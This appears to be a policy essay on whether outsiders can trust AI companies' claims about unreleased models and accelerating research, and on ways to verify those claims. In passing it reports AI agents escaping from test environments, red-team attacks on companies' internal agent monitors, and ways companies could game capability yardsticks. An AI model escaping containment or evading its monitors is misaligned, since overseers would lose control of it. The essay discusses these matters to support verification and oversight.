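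The usual remedy is to ask how long similar projects took and ignore what seems special about this one. *Planning Fallacy*, an online essay, recommends asking an experienced outsider. The forecasting tournament provides some support for this approach. The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers several principles and asked which ones they had used in their forecasts. Kokotajlo reports that using comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past cases, was the only principle that had a significant positive correlation with accuracy.

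When an AI company sets a date for building an automated researcher, it is partly predicting when its own staff will finish a project, so outsiders have reason to expect delay. Correcting the date is hard, though, because nobody has completed a similar project to compare it with.

### Company insiders who buy their own shares

Executives who buy shares in their own company risk their own money, while forecasters often lose little by being wrong. NBER's *Performance Evaluation in Financial Economics* explains that senior officers and all board members in the United States must report such trades to the regulator. The reports soon become public.

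*Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading* (Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser, 2003) used these reports to measure insiders' gains. It compared the returns on two imaginary portfolios, one of shares that insiders had bought over the previous year and one of shares they had sold, with what an investor would normally earn for taking similar risks. The purchases beat that benchmark by an average of more than 6% a year, while the sales showed no significant difference.

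The difference between buying and selling probably reflects insiders' reasons for trading. An executive may sell to pay for a house or to diversify their savings, but has less reason to buy unless they expect the price to rise. Insiders can also wait until they know something useful, whereas someone answering a survey has to give an opinion even if they don't. The 6% therefore measures insiders' judgement only when they chose to act on it.

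An earlier version, *The Profits to Insider Trading* (1999), covered trades reported between 1975 and 1996 and put the gain at about 0.4% a month, or nearly 5% a year. The advantage shrank quickly, with a third of the year's gain coming in the first month. Top executives, who presumably knew the most, earned no more than other insiders.

These figures may understate the value of secret information, because the law forbids insiders to trade on important facts that the company has not disclosed, and those who do are unlikely to report the trade. Percentage returns also don't show how much money insiders made, since even a high return on a small purchase brings in little. *Perks or Peanuts*, a later study of trades reported between 1986 and 2013, measured insiders' profits in dollars.

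An AI engineer who spent their savings on the company's shares would give better evidence of their beliefs than one who gave an interview. But the purchase would be a bet on its profits, which could grow a great deal without recursive self-improvement.

### How long the advantage lasts, and when closeness gets in the way

Private information was most useful in the near term for share traders, and for the Fed after 1991. Earlier, however, the Fed's advantage in forecasting inflation was at least as large a year ahead as for the next quarter. If D'Agostino and Whelan are right, that advantage came partly from knowing what the Fed's own policymakers would accept. Knowing an institution's plans may stay useful for longer than knowing its latest data, at least until the institution announces or changes those plans.

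None of these studies tested forecasts of events more than about 18 months away. Kokotajlo writes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years out and much less so at five, ten or twenty. That finding is about forecasters in general, so it doesn't show whether people with secret information would lose their advantage over the same period.

People close to a subject are not always optimistic about it. The Romers found no systematic error in the Fed staff's forecasts up to 1991, even though the staff worked for the institution that sets interest rates. Company directors were close to their businesses and still bought shares at good times. Buehler's students, by contrast, were predicting how soon they would finish their own work, with a plan in mind and no penalty for being late. The evidence for bias is strongest for forecasts like the students', and much weaker for insiders'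 forecasts of events that do not depend on their own effort.

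## How can claims about unseen models be exploited?

The students in Buehler's study had nothing to gain by misleading the psychologists who asked when they would finish. But an AI company describing a model that nobody else can see benefits if investors, recruits, customers and regulators believe certain things about it. This incentive can make the company's claims uninformative even when nobody lies.

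### Claims that cost nothing

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard theory of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose outsiders think there is a 40% chance that a company's unreleased model is strong. The company depends on investors' money and benefits from calling the model strong, so it will do so whatever it has seen. Because it would make the same claim about a weak model, the likelihood ratio is 1, and outsiders who understand the motive stay at 40%.

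A company's claims about an unreleased model can give outsiders some information if its interests are close enough to theirs. Suppose the model's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the company wants outsiders to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. Outsiders wouldn't trust an exact number, because they would expect the company to inflate it. But the company can credibly say "low" for a strength below 30 and "high" for one above, which leads outsiders to estimate 15 or 65. If the true strength is 20, the company wants outsiders to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it says "low". If the company wants outsiders to overestimate the model by 25 points or more, they learn nothing from what it says.

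The money at stake suggests a large gap between the company's interests and those of its audience. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, so each extra dollar per share would bring in about $800 million. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) put the company's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $895 billion, compared with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. An engineer privately warning a friend has much less reason to exaggerate, so the same words deserve more weight there than in a pitch to shareholders.

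### Evidence a company could show but doesn't

Outsiders have reason to think less of a company that could prove its claims but stays quiet, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981. Suppose a company's private test score is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and it can publish the score in a form anyone can check. If outsiders assumed that quiet companies had the average score, 3, companies with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Outsiders would then assume an average of 2 for the rest, so companies with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the assumed average to 1.5, so companies with a 2 would also publish, and only those with a 1 would stay quiet.

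This chain of reasoning fails if publishing is expensive. If publishing costs the equivalent of 1.2 points, only companies with a 4 or a 5 gain by doing it, and outsiders should assume 2 for the rest. At a cost of 3 points, even a company with a 5 stays silent, and outsiders learn nothing from its silence. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) describes another exception, when outsiders don't know whether a company has any evidence to show. If publishing is free but half of all companies never ran the test, those with a 1 or a 2 can hide among them, and outsiders should assume about 2.6 for a silent company.

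Anthropic defends its redactions from METR's assessment on grounds of cost, saying that the details could help rivals. Dye's exception, for cases where readers can't tell whether there is anything to disclose, hardly applies, because METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen. Readers would also be wrong to assume the worst about the hidden evidence, since METR found it informative and concluded that research had sped up.

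The risk of helping competitors justifies withholding some of the redacted material better than the rest. A rival could copy a training method directly. But Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that METR also listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the redactions. Such a forecast does not explain how to build the model, though a rival might use it to decide how hard to compete. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published pretraining losses since METR's assessment, so competitive risk does not always stop them from publishing.

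Disclosure probably does the most harm to the company with the best methods. The ordering in Grossman and Milgrom's argument then fails, because companies may withhold both very strong and very weak evidence. When a company says "this would help our competitors", outsiders often can't tell which kind of evidence it is withholding.

### Hints, chosen results and chosen witnesses

Staff can create excitement about an unseen model without claiming anything. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes how an OpenAI employee's post about Codex set off guesses, some based on numerology, about when the Astra model would come out. An account called "leo", with more than 34,000 followers, posts leaks, and "Chubby", with more than 130,000, spreads them. Writers, investors and executives add their own theories. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis,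 theorised that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. AI news accounts then shared his theory with siren emojis.

A hint about an unreleased model has no fixed meaning, so nobody can hold the person who made it to a specific claim. A reader who sees the same rumour on four accounts may also think it has four sources, when all of them are repeating one person's guess. The company gets publicity without having to plan, confirm or deny anything. Nothing in Axios' account suggests that OpenAI planned the post about Codex.

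Selective release is harder to spot because every published result can be true. According to Axios, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday in September, declared its research intern goal met that Sunday, and announced the Navier–Stokes proof by a stronger, unreleased model two days later. The proof is correct, but outsiders can't tell from it how many other problems the model tried.

An announced success is much weaker evidence of a strong model if the company tried many problems. Suppose a weak model has a 5% chance of solving any given famous problem and a strong model has a 50% chance. If a company names one problem in advance and its model solves it, the likelihood ratio in favour of a strong model is 10. If the company tries 20 problems and announces only successes, even a weak model has a 64% chance of solving at least one, and the likelihood ratio for hearing of at least one success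 is only about 1.6.

Companies also choose which statistics to put first. Anthropic presented "previously unreported data" in its June essay on self-improvement, and the only example in the introduction was the eightfold rise in code. Favaro and Clark wrote later in the essay that this figure overstates the productivity gain. Fortune (2026) repeated the figure the next day in a story about the company urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to go public.

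Some defenders also answer critics by appealing to newer models that the critics haven't seen. This reply is sometimes right, as METR's work with the hidden models suggested, but defenders can give it just as easily when it's wrong, pointing to the next model after each disappointing release.

A company can make its claims about an unreleased model more persuasive by letting a few people examine it, but the company chooses who they are. If two competent teams would interpret the evidence differently and the company admits only one, the public hears only that team's conclusion. Salvaggio describes METR as having "close ties to the industry it monitors", but METR still criticised Anthropic's redactions and August risk report, which put its access at risk. Even so, outsiders can't see which requests an evaluator decided not to make.

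### Betting on release dates

Some AI company staff have allegedly made money from private knowledge. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a prediction market, bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the account holders had inside information.

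In another case, OpenAI itself found that an employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reproduces a WIRED report, quotes this from an executive's internal message to staff. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

In the largest known case at an AI company, federal prosecutors accused a Google software engineer of using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets concerned Google's list of the year's most searched people, not AI models, according to Fortune (2026). The charges are allegations, but they show that American prosecutors will treat such bets as fraud.

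Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* noted that prediction markets have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets provide a "signal". This argument has some merit, because people lose money on a wrong bet, which makes a bet more credible than a mere claim. An outsider watching the price may learn a release date early, though whoever took the other side of the insider's bet loses money. But the price is very little evidence of self-improvement, since a company can release a mediocre model on time.

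Markets also give people a reason to spread rumours. Someone could buy shares at 30 cents, post a hint that lifts the price to 45 cents, and sell for a 50% profit whether or not the model ever appears. In the cases above, the traders only bet on something they are said to have known.

### Reasons to understate

Companies may also have reason to understate what their unreleased models can do, so it would be a mistake to assume that they always exaggerate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, calls for work tied to its threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Zinner, the company would record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. It would also carry out ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments, and publish risk reports subject to outside review. The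 policy has stricter recommendations for the industry as a whole, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

These duties are far less demanding than a halt, but they take money and attention, so a company just under the threshold has some reason to stay there. The public version of Anthropic's August report gave the speedup as less than 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. It looks as if Anthropic acted on that motive, though it may not have. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

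One document can contain both kinds of distortion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic made recursive self-improvement its core business plan and claimed it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Mowshowitz also thought the company played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal business. An investor who read the filing would expect rapid progress without worrying much about its consequences.

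### What a statement costs the speaker

One way to sort insiders' statements is by what the speaker loses if they turn out to be false.

| Statement | Example | What the speaker risks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | An OpenAI employee's post about Codex | Almost nothing | Readers supply the meaning |
| Interview | Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code | Embarrassment | The speaker can reinterpret it later |
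| System card | Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold | Contradiction by evaluators and users; fines | The company designs and reports most of the tests |
| Stock market filing | Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold | Lawsuits by investors; prosecution for deliberate lies | Cautious wording is hard to prove false |

System cards rank above interviews because they contain definite claims about a named model, which people can test if the company releases it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also bans developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very small compared with the sums in a share sale.

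A filing exposes a company to much larger legal claims. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or left out an important fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Executives who sign the document, directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, so lawyers check the wording line by line. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for it, though. The cover of Anthropic's third amendment carries the standard notice that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus."

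Lawyers also have good reason to add warnings, because investors sue over dangers that a company failed to mention but seldom over dangers that never arrived. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same list as the company's dispute with the Pentagon and its chief executive's reputation. A warning that something "may" happen is not contradicted if it doesn't. Even a firm forecast gives investors little to sue over, because the Supreme Court held in the 2015 Omnicare case that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong.

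Changes between versions of a filing are more informative than the cautious language that stays the same. Zinner traced how Anthropic rewrote one paragraph:

- On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it announced "a determination that we have met this threshold" and deleted a line stating that no current model exceeded it.

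Rijo explains that the amendment of 2 November mainly updated the accounts, so revising the safety text as well was Anthropic's choice. METR's assessment came out three days later. If Anthropic knew roughly what was in it, leaving the acceleration out of the filing would have risked a lawsuit. That risk may have made this information public sooner than voluntary disclosure would have.

The announcement of 10 November is much firmer than "may", but outsiders can't do much to check it. The policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and the company wrote that it was relying on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had stated in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements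 are consistent because the system card was about a single model and the announcement was about where research is heading. Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations, since benchmark scores arrive only after the research that produced them. But it did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Careful wording also tends to get lost when a claim is retold. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reported the 2 November amendment under a headline saying that recursive self-improvement was close. Anthropic could meet the threshold it had described while people still directed the research, so the company got a far stronger claim into circulation without making it. The same article conceded that sceptics would call such a filing partly promotion.

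### Warnings against the speaker's interest

The usual defence of insiders is that people rarely invent claims that damage themselves, and insiders' warnings invite regulation or a slowdown that would hurt their companies. Some of these warnings are also hard to explain as attempts to help sales. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

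A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also claiming that the product is powerful. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called Anthropic's June essay on self-improvement "potentially scary because it's also great marketing." Only the claim about danger goes against the company's interest, so a sceptic can accept that the speaker is sincerely afraid and still discount the claim about capability.

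Calling for a slowdown also costs a company little if nobody is likely to impose one. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had ruled out a pause because China would not join in, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as offering to slow down only if the whole industry does. As an illustration, if a mandatory pause would cost a company $10 billion and its appeal had a 2% chance of causing one, the appeal would cost $200 million on average. Anthropic could recover that with a 25-cent rise in its share price. A pause that bound every company might even protect the leading company's position.

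Companies' actions on regulation are therefore better evidence than their statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require. Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run is stronger evidence than any essay, because a delay slows a company's own work whether or not its rivals also delay.

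Individuals can make sacrifices too. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced in September that he was leaving because he thought his employer and OpenAI were racing to build systems that people might be unable to control. Giving up a job at a company that was about to go public is strong evidence that he believed what he said, although he could still have misjudged how soon such systems will arrive.

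Anthropic's admission that it failed to notice an earlier acceleration soon enough is one of the more believable sentences in its filing. It is partly a boast about speed, but it also reveals to investors and regulators that the company's monitoring had fallen behind its research, which few marketing departments would choose to disclose.

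## How could the claims be checked without releasing the models?

Outsiders would have less need to guess at a company's motives if they could check its claims. Releasing the model is the simplest way to allow this, but a company can also provide evidence beyond its own word without releasing the model. The available methods work best on claims about what a model can do today. Claims about how fast research is moving are harder to check, and forecasts are harder still.

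### Testing before release

Companies often give outside testers, such as a government institute or a non-profit, access to a new model shortly before launch. The testers set their own tasks and check whether the model performs as the company says. This tests premise 5, that insiders report faithfully, but only for claims about the model's present abilities.

Testers have usually had to work quickly. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and testers had disclosed by April 2026. Miclchen used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results.

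| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks, with access from 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
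| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Of these models, only GPT-5 came close. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. These cases may not be typical, since many companies never disclosed how long their testers had.

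A short test is less of a problem for insiders' claims than for safety claims. If a company says its model can do a week of engineering unaided, testers need to see it succeed only a few times. If the company says the model cannot help build a weapon, a week of failed attempts proves little, because a better prompt might have worked.

A company could mislead testers by giving them a different version of the model from the one its staff use. A larger problem is that these tests happen just before a model is released, so they miss the models a company keeps for itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluation before a company deploys a model internally.

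### Results that anyone can check

A company can also publish something the model produced. Mathematical proofs suit this well because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Readers have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they don't have to trust the author. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician found with an unreleased version of Claude was released in this form. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, none of which required access to the model.

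The result alone doesn't show how much a mathematician guided the work, what it cost or how many other problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders could find out the last of these by choosing the problems themselves. Suppose ten mathematicians each submit an unpublished problem on Monday, and on Friday the company has to publish whatever its model has produced. The company couldn't hide its failures, since everyone would know there were ten problems.

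Even then, the test covers only work that a computer can mark. Salvaggio's objection to benchmarks also applies, because proving a given theorem is different from deciding which research question is worth a month of computing time.

### Proving which model produced an answer

A correct proof could also have come from a different model, or from a person. In *verifiable ai inference*, vrypan (2026) describes a simple safeguard: whoever runs the model signs a certificate that includes the model's name and version, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The slightest change to the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The certificate is only as trustworthy as its signer, so outsiders still have to take a company's word if it signs its own certificates.

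A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need for a trusted signer. The company first publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. After running the model, the company produces a proof that those weights turned a given input into a given output. Some versions, called zero-knowledge proofs, reveal nothing else about the weights.

Such proofs have been too slow for everyday use. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report that they add hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. They propose checking a sample of the calculation instead. If a company secretly used a different model, most of the intermediate numbers would probably differ, and a few random checks would expose the switch. If the company altered only 5% of the numbers, 60 random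 checks would miss the change about 5% of the time (0.95^60).

Outsiders could also check claims using special hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers with a security chip that measures each stage of start-up and reports a hash of the result. A separate key server releases the decryption keys only if that hash matches approved software. Anthropic designed this to protect its weights and its users' data, and described the work as early research. It was also exploring whether other parties could validate the software and run their own key servers, which might let an outsider confirm what program had run. The outsider would still have to trust the chip and the data centre's physical security.

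All of these techniques prove where a result came from, but they don't show what it implies about the future. Even if a company proved that its newest model wrote a theorem in November, outsiders would be no better able to predict when that model's successors will design themselves. They also wouldn't know how many failed attempts the company had discarded.

### Standing access for evaluators

To measure research speed, evaluators need a series of internal models rather than a single one, along with spending records and interviews with staff, which is why METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. This access tests more of the insiders' argument than any other method, because evaluators can see whether the private evidence exists, whether it supports what staff say and whether staff interpret it competently (premise 4).

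METR's published principles for working with AI companies include several rules that protect its independence. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It also promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. It can afford to turn down company money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

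Other rules protect the companies. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, when METR is testing it or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks but leaves few colleagues able to challenge how an evaluator interprets the data. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies in the spring pilot, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish.

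A company could game standing access by putting forward its most persuasive staff for interviews or by withholding inconvenient data. Evaluators could make this harder by choosing projects and interviewees at random. METR has already taken a more adversarial approach to safety monitoring. Its *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks, in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. A Redwood Research employee joined the attack on OpenAI's system. In both exercises, the attackers found new vulnerabilities that a review of the companies' own documents might have missed.

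Chan and colleagues would go further and let governments place auditors inside some companies permanently. They compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and to the federal office that supervises national banks. A permanent auditor would depend less on the company's goodwill than METR does. But inspectors who spend years among people who believe the claims might come to believe them too, as the staff may have done.

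In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that verification can achieve much yet, because companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and the science of measuring loss of control is still immature. Cotra was writing about risk, but claims about research speed have the same problem. An auditor can verify a headcount, but a claim that research is "twice as fast" depends on how someone weighs a dozen measures. If competent people can weigh them differently, publishing the evidence is more useful than having one team certify the answer. METR has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

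### Indicators reported on a schedule

Regular reporting would stop companies from publishing figures only when they look good. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's Jack Clark, want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors. Their list covers three subjects:

- **How likely an intelligence explosion is.** Companies would report how far computing power, data, slow processes such as training runs and tasks that AI can't yet do are holding back progress. They would also report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers.
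- **Whether one has begun.** The indicators include the share of research contributions that AI produces and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.
- **Whether people still have control.** Companies would explain how they decide to use AI research systems more widely, which high-stakes decisions those systems affect and who oversees them. They would also report incidents.

The spending figures may sound dull, but they bear directly on the forecast. Economists use them to estimate the returns to research effort, *r*, which measures whether a growing AI workforce finds improvements faster than improvements become harder to find. Chan and colleagues assume that AI has taken over all the research and ignore shortages of computing power and data. If *A* is the quality of a company's software, its growth rate is then

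(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers add and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ/β is *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Existing studies suggest λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of *A* then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If *r* is instead 0.8, with β unchanged, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and nine take more than six years.

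Outsiders can't rule out the slower case. Chan and colleagues report estimates for three areas of AI research, and the 90% intervals for two include 0.8. They also measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in each area. The companies could replace that crude count with their own records of staff and computing power, but they would still have to separate the effect of better ideas from that of extra chips, since the two grew together in the past.

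A company can game an indicator by changing what it counts. For example, the share of work that Claude "leads" depends on how much help still counts as supervision. Regulators would need to set the definitions first and make companies recalculate old figures whenever a definition changes.

Companies can also reasonably object that indicators reveal secrets. OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher held steady at 150 to 165 into July 2026, then climbed to about 600 by late August. After seeing a chart of this spending, Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, made a best guess that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, competitors could infer from one chart roughly when OpenAI's staff got a much better model. Reporting a few months late, or only to auditors, would reduce the problem.

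Both OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some indicators voluntarily. Chan and colleagues call the coverage "incomplete and uneven".

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely next tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

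Pachocki mainly wanted to set limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI better. But a common measure would also let outsiders check whether several companies' models were improving faster than before, without access to any of them.

The companies' current figures aren't comparable. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. The companies may also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company's system splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,200, their average losses per token are 0.9 and 0.75, so the second model looks better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this if both companies used the same file.

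In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily build a shared test set. They worry more about cheating. A company could train a highly capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, so they would need to read the training code and data. They might also have to retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. A company that wanted to impress investors could instead lower its loss by training on the test text. OpenAI's proposal doesn't name anyone to check for either kind of cheating.

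Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds to a model. Like Larsen and colleagues, he thought companies could game it. A limit on pretraining would give them time to find better training methods and push them towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief reports. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the AECI but had almost the same loss, so loss alone would not have shown the improvement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

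Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much open-weight reasoning models improve when loss stays the same. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The figure may differ for closed models, and would probably change if companies had to rely on reinforcement learning alone. Perplexity is therefore useful as one indicator among several, but a flat perplexity curve would be poor evidence that progress had stopped.

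### Sealed forecasts

None of these methods shows whether insiders are good at predicting. To test that without revealing its forecasts right away, a company could write down a dated forecast, publish only its hash and release the text later. Anyone could then compute the hash of the released text and confirm that the company had not changed it. Robert Hooke did much the same in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it two years later.

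The company should add a long random string to the text before computing the hash. Otherwise a rival who knew the wording could try every plausible number until one produced the published hash.

Sealing would suit some of the information that Anthropic withheld from METR's assessment. Anthropic's forecasts of how future models will perform might help competitors now, but would be much less useful to them once those models are out. A company also has less reason to exaggerate in a sealed forecast, because the forecast can't attract investors until people can read it.

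The main way to cheat is to seal many forecasts and open only the correct ones. Suppose a company secretly seals five, each naming a different year from 2027 to 2031 for the first fully automated AI researcher. If that researcher appears in 2029, the company opens the 2029 forecast and stays quiet about the other four. The likelihood ratio is 1, because a company that sealed all five would have a correct forecast to open whether or not it had real insight. An outsider who knew of only one forecast might put the ratio at 4, assuming that a company with real insight would name the right year 80% of the time and a guesser 20% of the time.

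An independent registry could prevent this by recording who sealed each forecast, when they sealed it and when they must open it. It would count every forecast, including those from subsidiaries and from staff acting for the company, and treat any not opened on time as a miss. A judge would also have to mark down vague forecasts, since a forecast that AI "may" transform research is consistent with almost any outcome.

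Companies could also ask new employees to make forecasts before and after seeing private data, seal both sets, and later compare them with forecasts by informed outsiders. This would test whether private evidence improves insiders' forecasts (premises 3 and 4), though at first it could test only short-term ones. The best-known forecasts by Amodei and OpenAI were public statements, with no registry to keep their wording fixed or record which ones were wrong.

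### What companies must tell governments

The checks described so far depend on companies' consent unless the law requires them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. Developers must send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries could reveal a dangerous internal model before its release, but the law exempts them from public records requests and doesn't require developers to report how fast research is going.

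SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards it. According to Kaplan, some Anthropic models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer operations, so the laws may not cover some of the most capable models.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess serious risks and report on their models to the EU's AI Office. Chan and colleagues cite the code and both state laws in concluding that existing rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which indicators to report. A company could therefore comply with all three without telling anyone how much AI speeds up its research.

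Whistleblowers can expose some false claims. SB 53 protects employees who work on managing serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities. It wouldn't protect an engineer who posted a training curve online to show that progress was accelerating. Federal securities law may become more useful as AI companies sell shares to the public, because it protects people who report false statements made to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. An employee who had good reason to believe that a filing misstated the speedup would have legal protection and a financial reason to report it, though they might have misunderstood data from another team.

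Congress can go further and demand documents or testimony under oath. The journalist Kelsey Piper has called for it to subpoena Anthropic. So far, lawmakers have mostly made voluntary requests. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 51 Democrats had signed letters to the two companies after their agents escaped from test environments. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that these Democrats wanted the chief executives to testify under oath but depended on the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson. A Senate subcommittee heard from METR's president on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

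The Federal Trade Commission has already used stronger powers. On 26 October it demanded that Anthropic executives testify in its widening investigation of AI safety, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

Unlike any voluntary method, a subpoena could obtain forecasts that companies have already made. If Congress demanded every dated internal forecast from 2024 and 2025, outsiders could score them now and compare them with public forecasts from the same months, as economists did with the Federal Reserve's forecasts. Companies couldn't choose which ones to show, although they might have written few down. They would probably write even fewer afterwards, and a committee that published the documents carelessly could reveal the training methods that Anthropic says it is protecting.

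The table shows how far each method can test the three kinds of claim.

| Method | Current capability | Current research speedup | The forecast itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | No | No |
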